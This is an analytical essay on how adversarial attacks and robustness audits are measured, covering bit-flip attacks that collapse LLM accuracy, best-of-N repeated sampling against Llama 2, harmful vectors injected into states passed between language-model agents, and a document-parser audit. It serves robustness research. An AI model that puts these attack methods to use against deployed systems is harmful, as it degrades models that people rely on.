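In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 bits out of its 93 million. Flipping 100 randomly chosen bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

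Later attacks on language models needed even fewer flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites a case with three. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) needed only one on MMLU, a test with four possible answers to each question. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) used two on 50 mathematics problems and also tested random flips.

| Source | Model | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random control |
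|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 13 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 100 flips cost 0.6 points |
| *BitFlipScope* | Llama 3 8B | 3 | 67.3% | 0% | none given |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 1 | 77% | 0% | none given |
| Galil and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 | 78% | 0% | 70% accuracy after 27 flips |

In the last row, the damage is 39 points per chosen flip and about 0.3 per random flip. Galil and colleagues also found that for many image classifiers, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. These models therefore do have weak points, but they are very rare.

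These random controls flipped only sign bits, which determine whether a weight is positive or negative. Other bits form the exponent, which sets a weight's order of magnitude. Flipping one random exponent bit left Qwen3-30B-A3B with an accuracy of 6%. Choosing the bit carefully could have lowered accuracy by at most six more points. High damage per bit therefore shows that a few bits are special only if random flips of the same kind do much less damage.

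An average over random trials can hide rare, severe failures. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), 26 of 500 random bit-flip trials made the small language model OPT-125M nearly useless, while most had little effect. A trial could flip many bits, but in some of the worst trials, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse. Dividing the damage by the number of flips would have understated that bit's effect.

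The damage from flipping the most harmful bit does not show how many other bits could do similar damage. Guo and colleagues found 40 bits that could each, when flipped alone, push Qwen3-14B with 16-bit weights below the accuracy of random guessing. They found only two when they attacked just the 8-bit weights of a compressed version. The most harmful flip lowered accuracy by 77 points in the 16-bit version and 71 in the compressed one, so the two would look about equally fragile if compared on these figures alone.

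The results also vary between runs. In five runs on one small classifier, Rakin and colleagues needed between 7 and 17 flips to bring accuracy below 11%. Guo and colleagues report the best result for the attacker from three runs, each evaluated on 100 questions.

Wang, Larson and colleagues show in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (November 2026) how much the damage per flipped bit depends on the rule that selects the bits. They flipped 64 bits chosen by each of five rules, one at a time. In the language model Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 flips chosen by one rule at least halved accuracy on MMLU, compared with one of 64 for each of two other rules. The rule that did best on Mistral-7B found no such bit in Gemma-2-2B.

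It found only one in Llama-2-7B, but this makes the model look safer than it is. Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 47.1% before any flip, and random guessing gives 25%, so a model reduced to guessing would lose 47% of its accuracy, just short of half. Yet 61 of the 64 bits raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, from about 8 to over 1,000.

Flips can also interact. In one of Galil and colleagues' tests on the image classifier ShuffleNetV2, one flip removed 59.5% of the accuracy, two removed 53.7% and three removed 82.4%. They explain that two flips in the same image filter can partly cancel. A filter that detects edges gives neighbouring pixels weights of opposite sign. Reversing one sign ruins the comparison between the pixels, and reversing the other as well partly restores it.

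### Small denominators

Damage per perturbed element becomes unreliable when the perturbation is very small, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies noise. Suppose a document parser's error rate varies by 2 percentage points between runs on the same page. A speck that covers 0.1% of the page may then appear to cause 2 points of damage, or 20 points for each 1% of the page covered. A stain that covers 10% of the page and causes 30 points of real damage scores only 3 on the same scale. Repeating the test on the unperturbed page would show that the speck's score could be noise.

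Local gain has a similar problem with class labels, because a label changes all at once. If a wrong label counts as damage of 1, an image that changes class after a perturbation of length 0.001 has a gain of 1,000. An image half as far from the class boundary has a gain of 2,000, and the gain has no upper limit. Auditors can avoid this by calculating the gain from the model's scores for each class.

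### The choice of unit

The ranking of two attacks by damage per perturbed element can reverse when the element is a single colour value instead of a pixel. Suppose two attacks on colour images each lower accuracy by 24 percentage points. Attack A changes all three colour values in each of four pixels, and attack B changes one value in each of six pixels. Attack A does more damage per changed pixel (6 points against 4), but attack B does more per changed value (4 points against 2).

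| | Pixels changed | Values changed | Damage per pixel | Damage per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Attack B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Attack A does more damage per perturbed pixel, but attack B does more per perturbed colour value. *Sparse-RS* (2020) treats a limit on pixels and a limit on colour values as separate threat models and warns against comparing the two directly.

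The same problem occurs in text. Misspelling three words by changing one letter in each changes three words and three characters. Replacing an eight-letter word with another that shares none of its letters changes one word and eight characters.

For stored weights, damage per bit and damage per weight can differ greatly because one fault can change many weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effect of one selected fault on a weight matrix in Llama-3-8B. The fault changes one weight in the uncompressed model and 8 or 70 in two compressed formats. In simulations of two other formats, it changes 7.3 million and 16.8 million. An attack on the format with 16.8 million changed weights could have the highest damage per bit and the lowest damage per weight.

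Damage per unit of L1 can also differ from damage per changed value. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* shows experimentally that an L1 budget does not determine how successful attacks divide the change among values. If two attacks do the same damage with the same L1 total, their damage per unit of L1 is equal, but the one that changes fewer values does more damage per changed value.

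### Unequal costs

Damage per element doesn't account for how hard each element is to change. In a factory, for example, an attacker may find it much harder to falsify readings from a sensor in a locked cabinet than from one on an outside wall.

Suppose that in the five-weight model, changing the first element takes an attacker 5 units of effort and changing each of the others takes 1. Changing the first still does the most damage of any single element, 0.8, but that is only 0.16 per unit of effort, compared with 0.4 for the second. Changing the last four elements together also does 0.8 of damage and takes only 4 units, so protecting the first element alone would leave the easier attack open.

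Some elements may be impossible to change. *DeepHammer* (2020) takes into account that an attacker can flip only some of the bits in a real memory chip, and it considers at most one flip per page of memory (a block that the computer manages as a unit). A list of the most damaging bits may therefore include many that pose no practical threat.

### Averaging ratios

An auditor with many test cases can average each case's ratio of damage to perturbation size, or divide the average damage by the average perturbation size. The two methods can give very different results.

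| | Damage | Area | Damage / area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 |
| Case 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| Average | 0.085 | 0.0355 | 25.9 or 2.4 |

The mean of the two ratios, 25.9, gives both cases equal weight. The ratio of the means, 0.085 / 0.0355 = 2.4, weights them by area, so case 2 counts 70 times as much as case 1.

The mean of the ratios is very sensitive to small areas. If case 1 covered 0.0005 of the page instead of 0.001, the mean of the ratios would rise to 50.9, but the ratio of the means would rise only to 2.41.

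The choice of averaging method can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second policy causes damage of 0.10 on an area of 0.01 in both cases, so its efficiency is 10 by either method. It ranks below the first policy by the mean of the ratios but above it by the ratio of the means.

The mean of the ratios estimates the efficiency of a typical case, and the ratio of the means gives the total damage per unit of total perturbed area. An auditor should state which one a score uses, because the two can differ widely. For random placement on one parser, Chen and colleagues report an efficiency of 10.9, but their average damage divided by their average footprint is 2.5.

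### Reporting damage with its budget

The simplest remedy is to report the budget and the damage together. Cinà, Villani and colleagues do this for *σ-zero* by giving the success rate at several limits on the number of changed values. The table compares *σ-zero* with EAD, an older attack based on the L1 norm, on one CIFAR-10 model.

| Attack | Up to 24 values | Up to 50 values | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
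| *σ-zero* | 76.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| EAD | 16.3% | 30.4% | 100% |

Without a limit on the number of perturbed values, the two attacks look equally strong, although *σ-zero* is much better when the limit is small. Dividing its success rate by the limit would give 3.2 percentage points per value at a limit of 24 and 1.9 at a limit of 50. A reader who saw only one of these ratios could not tell how often the attack succeeds.

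On a plot of damage against k, the slope of a line from the origin to a point on the curve is the average damage per element, and the slope between neighbouring values of k is the marginal damage. Such a plot would separate two of the heat-exchanger networks, S-DeepONet and POD-DeepONet. Successful attacks cause average errors of 26.4% and 26.8% respectively when one input is changed, but 52.1% and 26.5% when five are changed.

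Galil and colleagues summarise this kind of curve by averaging the relative loss of accuracy over the first N flips:

mAR(N) = (AR(1) + AR(2) + … + AR(N)) / N

Here AR(k) is the share of the original accuracy lost after k flips. With N = 10, a model that loses all its accuracy at the first flip scores 100%, and one that keeps its full accuracy through five flips and loses it all at the sixth scores 50%. With N = 5, the second model would score 0%, so N has to match the number of flips an attacker could plausibly make.

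Damage per perturbed element is comparable only between attacks with similar budgets. Suppose an attacker picks k elements of the five-weight model at random and moves each by 0.1 in the harmful direction. The average damage per element is 0.32 for every k, because the average weight is 3.2. Choosing the best element gives 0.80 at k = 1, which is 2.5 times as much. At k = 5, choosing carefully also gives 0.32, because all five elements are perturbed. Comparing five carefully chosen elements with one random element would therefore wrongly suggest that careful selection is useless.

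The 2019 result for ResNet-18 also comes from attacks with different budgets. The 13 chosen flips removed about 900 times as much accuracy per bit as the 100 random ones, but that factor could be different if both attacks had flipped 13 bits. The totals are easier to interpret: the 13 chosen flips removed nearly all the accuracy, and the 100 random flips removed almost none.

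## How should targeted and random perturbations be compared?

Suppose an auditor searches for harmful changes to ten pixels and reduces a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 40%. The search may have found a specific weakness, such as a few pixels that the model relies on too heavily. Or the model may be so fragile that almost any change to ten pixels would make it misclassify an image. To tell which, the auditor adds a random control that changes ten pixels at random in the same images.

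If accuracy under the random control stays at 89%, the damage depends on which pixels change and how. If it falls to 42%, the choice of pixels and changes hardly matters, and dust or a noisy camera will probably cause the same errors. Roy and colleagues use similar reasoning for their heat-exchanger networks, taking the near-zero success rate of random perturbations as confirmation that the networks' weaknesses are structural.

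The gap in damage between targeted and random perturbations is less informative under some norms, because random changes under those norms do little damage to almost any model.

### Why random directions do little damage

Take a linear model with d inputs, weights w and an L2 budget of ε. The worst perturbation points along w and changes the output by ε‖w‖₂. A random perturbation of the same length is εu, where u is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. This is true however one rotates the axes, including when one axis points along w. Therefore

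average of (w · δ)² = ε²‖w‖₂² / d

typical change = ε‖w‖₂ / √d

where "typical" means the root mean square. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and √3,072 is about 55, so a random step does about 1/55 of the worst-case damage. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph the factor is 388. In the five-weight model it is only 2.2, with a typical change of 0.41 against a worst case of 0.93.

This ratio does not depend on the weights. Any locally linear model would show a 55-fold gap on CIFAR-10 under an L2 budget, even one with no especially sensitive pixels. An auditor who finds this gap has good evidence that noise at that budget is harmless. To show that the model is unusually weak, the auditor would have to compare its worst-case damage with that of other models.

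Under L-infinity, the gap does depend on the weights. If every value moves by the full ε in a random direction, the typical change in output is ε‖w‖₂, while the worst case is ε‖w‖₁. For the five weights and ε = 0.1, these changes are 0.93 and 1.6. The ratio of the worst case to the typical change is again √d when all d weights are equal, but it is close to 1 when one weight dominates. A small gap may therefore mean that the model depends on very few inputs.

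The same factor governs how much noise it takes to change a classifier's answer. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) drew a random line through an image and measured how far along it, in either direction, the class changes. For a linear classifier, this distance is on the order of √d times the distance to the nearest boundary. The distance varies a lot between lines because some run almost parallel to the boundary. With two classes and 3,072 values, it is more than 82 times the shortest distance for half of all random lines.

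Their theorem also covers an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case perturbation. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only about 10, regardless of image size. Even a limited search therefore makes a mostly random perturbation much more effective, so a control that includes such a search no longer represents noise.

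For neural networks, the result requires nearly flat boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that can be placed against any point of the boundary, on either side, without crossing it. This radius must be at least 500 times the image's distance from the boundary when m is 1% of d, and at least 15,000 times for a single random line in 3,072 dimensions. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes, not to the sharp corners where several classes meet.

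In tests on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images each, the average perturbation was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length for subspaces between a quarter and a hundredth of the full dimension. The flatness of the boundaries was checked only by plotting slices of them, since curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions. The evidence is therefore strong for searches in random subspaces but more indirect for single random directions.

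### Random choice in the five-weight model

The comparison changes under an L0 budget. A policy that picks k of the five elements at random and pushes each by 0.1 in the harmful direction does 0.32k of damage on average. The table compares this with the targeted policy, which picks the k elements with the largest weights. In the last column, the direction of each push is also random.

| k | Targeted choice | Random choice, harmful direction | Targeted / random | Random choice, random direction: typical size |
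|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.28 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

The advantage of targeted over random perturbations shrinks as the perturbation budget k grows, so an audit with a large budget can miss a weakness that would be obvious at k = 1.

Comparing the policies at unequal budgets is worse, because it would make the random policy look stronger here. Three random elements do 0.96 of damage on average, while one targeted element does 0.80. The three random elements do more damage than the targeted one in 60% of draws, exactly those that include the element with weight 8.

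When the directions are random, upward and downward changes cancel, so the expected change is zero at every k. An auditor who reports the average signed change would wrongly conclude that random perturbations have no effect. The root mean square change is 0.41 at k = 1, and the largest possible change is 0.80, the same as for the targeted policy. The right summary depends on the harm. If a temperature forecast is equally bad when it is too high or too low, the summary should ignore the sign. If only an underestimate is dangerous, half of these perturbations are harmless, but the signed average still hides the harmful half.

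A policy that picks elements at random and pushes them in the harmful direction is already partly targeted, because it uses the signs of the weights. Comparing it with a fully targeted policy shows how much choosing the location adds to the damage. To measure the effect of choosing the direction, the auditor keeps the best elements and randomises the signs of their perturbations. At k = 3, the resulting output change averages zero and has a typical size of 0.92, compared with 1.40 when the direction is also chosen.

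### A matched design

A fair comparison changes only the rule that picks the perturbation.

1. Use the same inputs for both policies, and treat inputs that the model already gets wrong in the same way.
2. Let both policies draw from the same set of allowed perturbations. Chen and colleagues do this for the five placement policies in their document-parser audit.
3. Match the size of the perturbations on each input, and not only the upper limit.
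4. Give both policies the same number of model queries, counting the backward passes that compute gradients.
5. Repeat the random draws, and report their spread and the worst result as well as the average.
6. Compare the policies input by input, and give a confidence interval for the difference.

A random perturbation can be too weak a control if it matches only the attack's upper limit. An L-infinity attack usually moves most values by the full limit, ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε moves each value by half as much on average, and its L2 length is about 58% of the attack's. Moving every value by exactly ε with a random sign removes the difference. The problem hardly arises for images under L2, because in 3,072 dimensions (the size of a 32×32 RGB image), about 95% of points drawn uniformly from a ball lie within 0.1% of the radius from its surface.

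Testing more random perturbations lets an auditor rule out lower failure rates. If 50 random perturbations of an input cause no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of such perturbations would. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 random perturbations with no failures.

The confidence interval for the difference should account for the pairing of results, since both policies were applied to the same inputs. Suppose that, out of 200 images, the targeted policy spoils 40 and the random policy 24, a difference of eight percentage points. Both policies spoil 20 of the images, the targeted policy alone spoils another 20, and the random policy alone spoils 4. The 95% interval from these paired results runs from 3.3 to 12.7 points. If the auditor treats the two sets of results as independent, the interval widens to 0.9 to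 15.1 points.

With several random draws per image, the auditor averages the draws for each image before taking the difference. Ten draws on each of 200 images still cover only 200 images, and treating them as 2,000 independent tests would make the interval far too narrow. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites an earlier warning that small evaluations of language models yield wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. For the same reason, a random control with a handful of inputs may settle very little.

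### When does random sampling become a search?

Recording the damage from one randomly drawn perturbation measures the effect of noise. An auditor who draws a thousand random perturbations and keeps the most damaging one is following a targeted policy, because the choice depends on the model's answers.

Let p be the probability that one random draw makes the model fail on a given input. The probability that at least one of N independent draws does is

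1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent random draw has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance of at least one success is 1% after one draw, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. In a published comparison of two attacks on language models, one method had 392 attempts at each goal and the other had one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the resulting success rates measure different quantities. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

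They also show that simple repetition can be effective. Sending each unaltered test prompt to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with more randomness in its answers, produced at least one success on 83% of prompts. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 purpose-built attacks on the same model. The two studies judged success differently, so the five-point gap means little. Comparisons between a purpose-built attack and random sampling should allow both the same number of attempts.

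A single-draw average cannot predict the best-of-N result, because it doesn't show how p, the chance that one draw succeeds, varies between inputs. If p is 1% on each of 100 inputs, the best of 100 draws succeeds on about 63 of them. If p is 100% on one input and zero on the rest, the single-draw average is still 1%, but the best of 100 draws succeeds only on that one input. In the Llama 2 experiments, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% over most of the range as the settings became more random, while the best-of-49 rate rose. On many prompts, the chance of success had risen slightly from almost zero.

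Random sampling is a poor way to find the most damaging perturbation when there are many dimensions. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs and an L2 budget, the best of 1,000 random directions causes about 6% of the worst-case damage, and the best of a million causes about 9%. In the five-weight model, however, picking one element at random ten times has an 89% chance of including the most harmful one.

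Random search finds more damaging perturbations than independent random draws because it builds on earlier results. It proposes a random change to the current perturbation and keeps it only if the damage rises. Square Attack, the black-box attack in RobustBench's standard test, does this with square patches of the image. For a linear model with 3,072 equal weights and an L-infinity budget, a search can start from random signs and try flipping each one once, in random order. It reaches the worst case after about 3,072 queries, while the best of 3,072 independent draws reaches about 6% of that damage. Both procedures use random numbers and the same number of queries, so calling a control "random" doesn't describe it well enough.

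An auditor can compare targeted and random perturbations by reporting the damage from each policy after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. The random policy's average damage after one query measures the effect of ordinary noise. The highest damage it has found after more queries shows what an attacker could achieve through persistence alone. The gap between that and the targeted policy's highest damage after the same number of queries shows how much the guidance adds.

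### A random control inside a multi-agent system

A random control is also useful when the perturbation changes a model's internal states. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, studied a system of four language-model agents that pass each other internal states instead of text. Adding certain vectors derived from attacked runs to those states made the system fail at school mathematics problems. But any large vector might disrupt the system, so the drop in accuracy did not show that these vectors were more damaging than random ones of the same size.

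The control compared each derived vector with three random vectors of the same shape and L2 length, added at the same place and layer. It covered 12 configurations, spanning three agents and four kinds of internal state. The derived vector gave lower accuracy than the random average in all 12, by 18.8 percentage points on average. The table averages the results over the three agents. "Keys" and "values" are the two sets of stored numbers that one agent passes to the next.

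| Where the vector was added | Derived vector | Random vectors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own state | 81.1% | 91.4% | 10.3 points |
| Keys | 65.5% | 89.6% | 24.1 points |
| Values | 87.8% | 92.4% | 4.6 points |
| Keys and values | 47.2% | 83.5% | 36.3 points |

A low score caused by gibberish is weak evidence about a system's reasoning, so Wang, Huang and colleagues checked separately for broken output. They counted responses with no answer to extract and responses that were empty or corrupted, and allowed at most 2% of each when selecting settings for the mathematics problems. In the random controls, at most 1.8% of responses lacked an answer and at most 0.3% were corrupted.

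The full results show that in two of the 12 configurations, the summary compares a derived vector with random vectors added at a higher strength. At equal strength, the average gap would be 21.4 points, so the summary understates the effect.

The way they chose the settings has the opposite effect. They tried different layers, then eight strengths at the best layer, and kept the setting where the derived vector did the most harm without breaking the output. They did no such search for the random vectors. A wider comparison at weak, medium and strong settings is less affected by this problem, though those settings came from the same search. There the derived vectors did more harm in 34 of 36 cases, and average accuracy was 77.9% with the derived vectors and 90.6% with the random ones.

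Three random vectors per setting are too few to show how often a random vector does severe damage. In one medium-strength setting, the three vectors gave an average accuracy of 60.5% with a standard deviation of 46.4 points, which is possible only if at least one of them pushed accuracy below 10%. The derived vector gave 59.3% in that setting, almost the same as the random average.

The baseline is unclear too. The undisturbed system scored 87.0% on 300 problems, but ten of the 12 random averages are higher, and it seems unlikely that random vectors improved the system. In one setting all three random vectors gave 93.8%, which 106 correct answers out of 113 would produce but no whole number out of 300 can. The control therefore seems to have used, at least in part, the study's smaller set of 113 problems, so subtracting its results from 87.0% would not show how much harm random vectors do.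 On a set that small, the gaps of about four points for values amount to four or five problems.

These flaws can't explain the large gaps for keys. But random vectors are an easy standard to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all directions miss whatever the model is sensitive to. Wang, Huang and colleagues therefore added two more controls for the states passed between agents, using vectors built from ordinary differences between undisturbed runs. The derived vectors did more harm than these controls in all nine configurations, by between 3.5 and 50.4 points. This is better evidence that the content of the vectors matters.

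### The case for measuring random failures

Random perturbations can be the main subject of an audit as well as its control. A camera in a factory may never face an attacker but will certainly face sensor noise. For such a system the useful quantity is probabilistic robustness:

probabilistic robustness of x = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for δ drawn from a stated noise distribution

Averaging the probability of failure over inputs gives a figure for the whole model. According to *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Webb and colleagues gave the first formal definition of probabilistic robustness in 2019, and Rice and colleagues described a continuous range of measures between the average and the worst case in 2021. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) presents the probability as the more practical measure because it measures how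 likely a failure is, not merely whether one exists. A safety engineer can compare this probability with an acceptable failure rate.

The probability of failure under random perturbations is also easier to estimate than the worst case, because random draws give an estimate with an ordinary confidence interval, whereas an attack gives only a bound. Very rare failures need a more efficient method. Webb and colleagues used multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate a probability of one in a million, a program might keep the tenth of its samples that come closest to failure, generate new samples at least as close, and repeat. Six such stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give a combined probability of one in a million.

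Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that probabilistic robustness is never lower than robust accuracy for the same inputs and budget. If no allowed perturbation makes the model fail, a random one can't either. The difference can be very large. *PROVEN* (2018), an early method for proving such probabilities, could certify much larger perturbations than a worst-case analysis while allowing only a small risk of failure.

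*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both quantities for 229 models. The table shows three versions of one CIFAR-10 classifier. The paper's attack results cover all images, but its noise results cover only images that the model classified correctly without noise. The table therefore also gives the noise results as a share of all images, calculated by multiplying them by the model's accuracy on unperturbed images.

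| Training | No perturbation | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, images first correct | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.12, images first correct | Noise 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| On noisy images | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| On adversarial examples | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |

The ordinary model keeps 97.6% of its correct answers under the weaker noise but loses all of them under AutoAttack, so a noise test alone would not reveal its vulnerability to the attack.

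The choice of denominator reverses a ranking. Among images classified correctly before noise was added, the model trained on adversarial examples does best at both noise levels. Among all images, it does worst at 0.03, by about nine points, because it misclassified more images before noise was added. Zhang, Wang and colleagues exclude those mistakes because keeping a wrong answer under noise doesn't show robustness. This justifies not counting them as successes, but one could equally count them as failures, as in the attack column. A user of the noisy factory camera would care about the share of all images classified correctly.

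They conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that separate methods of training for it may have limited practical use. This conclusion is weaker at low noise levels, where the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the gain when all images are counted. Others are still developing such methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training models to withstand most perturbations instead of all, as a compromise between accuracy and caution. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives the most extreme adversarial examples less weight during training, so that the model does not sacrifice too much to resist them, and reports consistent gains in probabilistic robustness.

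Any figure for random failures depends on the noise distribution. At a noise level of 0.12, the ordinary model in the table keeps 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise but only 31% under Gaussian noise. The true distribution is rarely known, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose searching a family of distributions for the one that gives the lowest result. This is more cautious, but the wider the family, the more the search resembles an attack. They also prove that if the family includes distributions that always produce one chosen perturbation, the lowest result equals robust accuracy.

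*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite sample can verify that the failure probability around an input is below a given limit. Sampling can only support a claim at some confidence level. For example, about 3,000 draws without a failure give 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.1%. Engineers accept such claims for many physical components, so the objection seems to me weaker for ordinary noise than for guarantees against very rare failures.

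The stronger objection to naive random sampling is that it underestimates the threat from an efficient adversary, which would use optimisation to find harmful perturbations. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023) make this point in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, and instead simulate the adversary by running attacks plausibly within its resources.

The estimate can fail badly for a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs. Suppose an image's distance from the decision boundary is half the L2 budget. An attacker who knows the weights can cross the boundary in one step, but a random perturbation that uses the full budget has a probability of less than one in 10¹⁹⁰ of crossing it, so random testing would not reveal the problem in practice.

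Some attackers rely on chance because they lack the access or skill to do better. Even for them, the probability of failure per draw understates the risk, because they can try again. If random noise makes a model fail on an image once in 10,000 draws, the model's probabilistic robustness on that image is 99.99%, but an attacker who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of success.

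## What happens when one audit reports all the measures?

Chen and colleagues' audit of document parsers reports footprint, absolute damage and efficiency for the same pages, so readers can compare the rankings each measure gives. Their auditing framework, ProSA, is a response to footprint bias, the habit of judging a mark on a page by the area it covers.

### How the audit works

A document parser takes a page image and returns a list of blocks, each with a box that gives its position, a category such as title or table, and the text inside. ProSA adds a mark to the image, runs the parser again and compares the new list with the one from the unmarked page. Chen and colleagues did this for 1,000 pages from two public collections, PubLayNet and DocLayNet, with two parsers, MinerU and PP-StructureV3.

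The marks belong to nine families: horizontal, vertical and diagonal creases, thin horizontal lines, faint bands, circular stamps, irregular patches, clusters of dots, and rectangles that fade part of the page into its background. A mark can go along the edge of a block, inside one, midway between two neighbours, or anywhere on the page. Five policies choose from this set:

- The random policy draws the family, its settings and the type of placement by chance.
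- The rule-based policy looks at how densely block boundaries lie and at the gaps between blocks.
- A language model with hints reads a description of the layout that points out likely weak spots.
- A language model without hints reads only the types and coordinates of the blocks.
- A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, looks at the page and picks a family and a type of placement. A program then works out the exact position.

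In the audit's first phase, Chen and colleagues applied 29 fixed configurations to all 1,000 pages. The configurations included a one-pixel-wide crease along the edge of a block and an erasure of 20% of the page. In the second phase, each policy chose marks for the same pages.

### Covered area, block loss and character errors

ProSA's measure of size is the footprint as a share of the whole page, which Chen and colleagues call the total occlusion ratio (TOR).

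The main measure of damage is the block-level structural loss rate (B-SLR), or block loss for short:

block loss = blocks that do not survive / blocks in the clean output

ProSA compares each original block with the block in the new output whose box overlaps it most. The original block survives only if the area the two boxes share is at least 10% of the area they cover together. The longest sequence of characters that occurs in the same order in both blocks' texts, with gaps allowed, must also be at least half as long as the longer text.

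The second measure of damage is the character error rate (CER). For each block, it is the edit distance between the clean text and the new text, divided by the length of the clean text. A block with no overlapping counterpart gets a CER of 1. ProSA averages these rates over all blocks that contain text.

Block loss and average CER can both rise when no text has disappeared. Suppose a crease makes the parser merge a paragraph of 100 characters with one of 300, and the merged block contains all 400 characters in the right order. The short paragraph makes up only a quarter of the merged text, so ProSA counts it as lost. Its CER is 300/100, or 300%, because all the characters of the long paragraph count as insertions. ProSA does not count the long paragraph as lost, and its CER is 100/300, or 33%. Block loss is therefore 50% and average CER is 167%. So an average CER of 0.226 does not necessarily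 mean that the parser garbled 22.6% of the characters.

### How well does area predict damage?

Across the 29 fixed configurations, footprint predicts CER only weakly. R², the share of the variation in CER that a straight-line fit to footprint accounts for, is 0.384 for MinerU and 0.110 for PP-StructureV3. Block loss predicts CER better, with R² values of 0.727 for MinerU and 0.916 for PP-StructureV3. When Chen and colleagues varied the two thresholds for survival, the R² for block loss was at least 0.627 for MinerU and 0.889 for PP-StructureV3.

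Each of the 29 data points is an average over 1,000 pages, so a high R² doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a single page. To check individual pages, Chen and colleagues pooled 42,000 results per parser and selected the 10% with the highest block loss. Of these, 74% for MinerU and 83% for PP-StructureV3 were also in the top 10% for CER. Selecting by footprint gave 23% and 21%, and a random selection would give about 10%.

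However, block loss and CER would agree to some extent whatever the parser did, because both match blocks in the same way and compare the same two texts. When a block with text fails the similarity test, more than half of the characters in the longer text have no counterpart in the other. Each of them needs an edit, so

edit distance > ½ × length of the longer text ≥ ½ × length of the clean text

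Every such block therefore has a CER above 50%. These blocks make up about 61% of MinerU's block loss and 77% of PP-StructureV3's. The rest of the loss comes from boxes that overlap too little, and a block with no overlap has a CER of 1 by definition. So the R² values of 0.727 and 0.916 are weak evidence that block loss predicts any harm beyond what the text comparison already measures.

The published R² of 0.727 between MinerU's block loss and CER also looks wrong. Block loss is the sum of box failures and text failures, which have published R² values with CER of 0.927 and 0.893. If both kinds of failure rise with CER, the R² for their sum must be at least 0.893, the lower of the two values. The 0.727 must therefore be an error or come from different data.

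Footprint does better as a predictor of block loss. In the fixed configurations, its R² is 0.780 for MinerU but only 0.150 for PP-StructureV3. In 13 further configurations with randomly drawn settings, it is below 0.05 for both parsers. How well footprint predicts damage therefore depends on the parser, the measure of damage and the mix of marks in the test.

ProSA also splits lost blocks by cause. If the mark covers at least 30% of a block's box, the loss counts as direct occlusion. All other losses count as topological, including merged blocks, changed categories and text that became unreadable without being covered. For MinerU, footprint has an R² of 0.927 with occlusion losses and 0.004 with topological losses. The share of blocks that the mark touches has an R² of 0.044 with occlusion losses and 0.623 with topological losses. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, since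 a mark has to cover much of a block for the loss to count as occlusion. The contrast still explains how a pen line and a coffee stain can both remove a row of text, and why footprint helps predict the loss only for the stain.

Chen and colleagues also tested blur, noise, JPEG compression and changes in brightness. These affect essentially the whole page at every strength, so footprint gives no information about how they differ. Block loss still ranked these 12 conditions in nearly the same order as CER, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.937, although the built-in overlap applies here too.

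### Question answering as an outside test

Because block loss and CER overlap, stronger evidence must come from tasks that use the parsed text. A language model wrote 975 questions about 349 of the pages. Each expected answer was a short phrase that both parsers had transcribed identically from the clean page. A model then answered the questions from the parsed text alone, and only exact matches counted as correct. On clean pages, it answered 63.5% of the questions correctly from MinerU's text and 63.6% from PP-StructureV3's.

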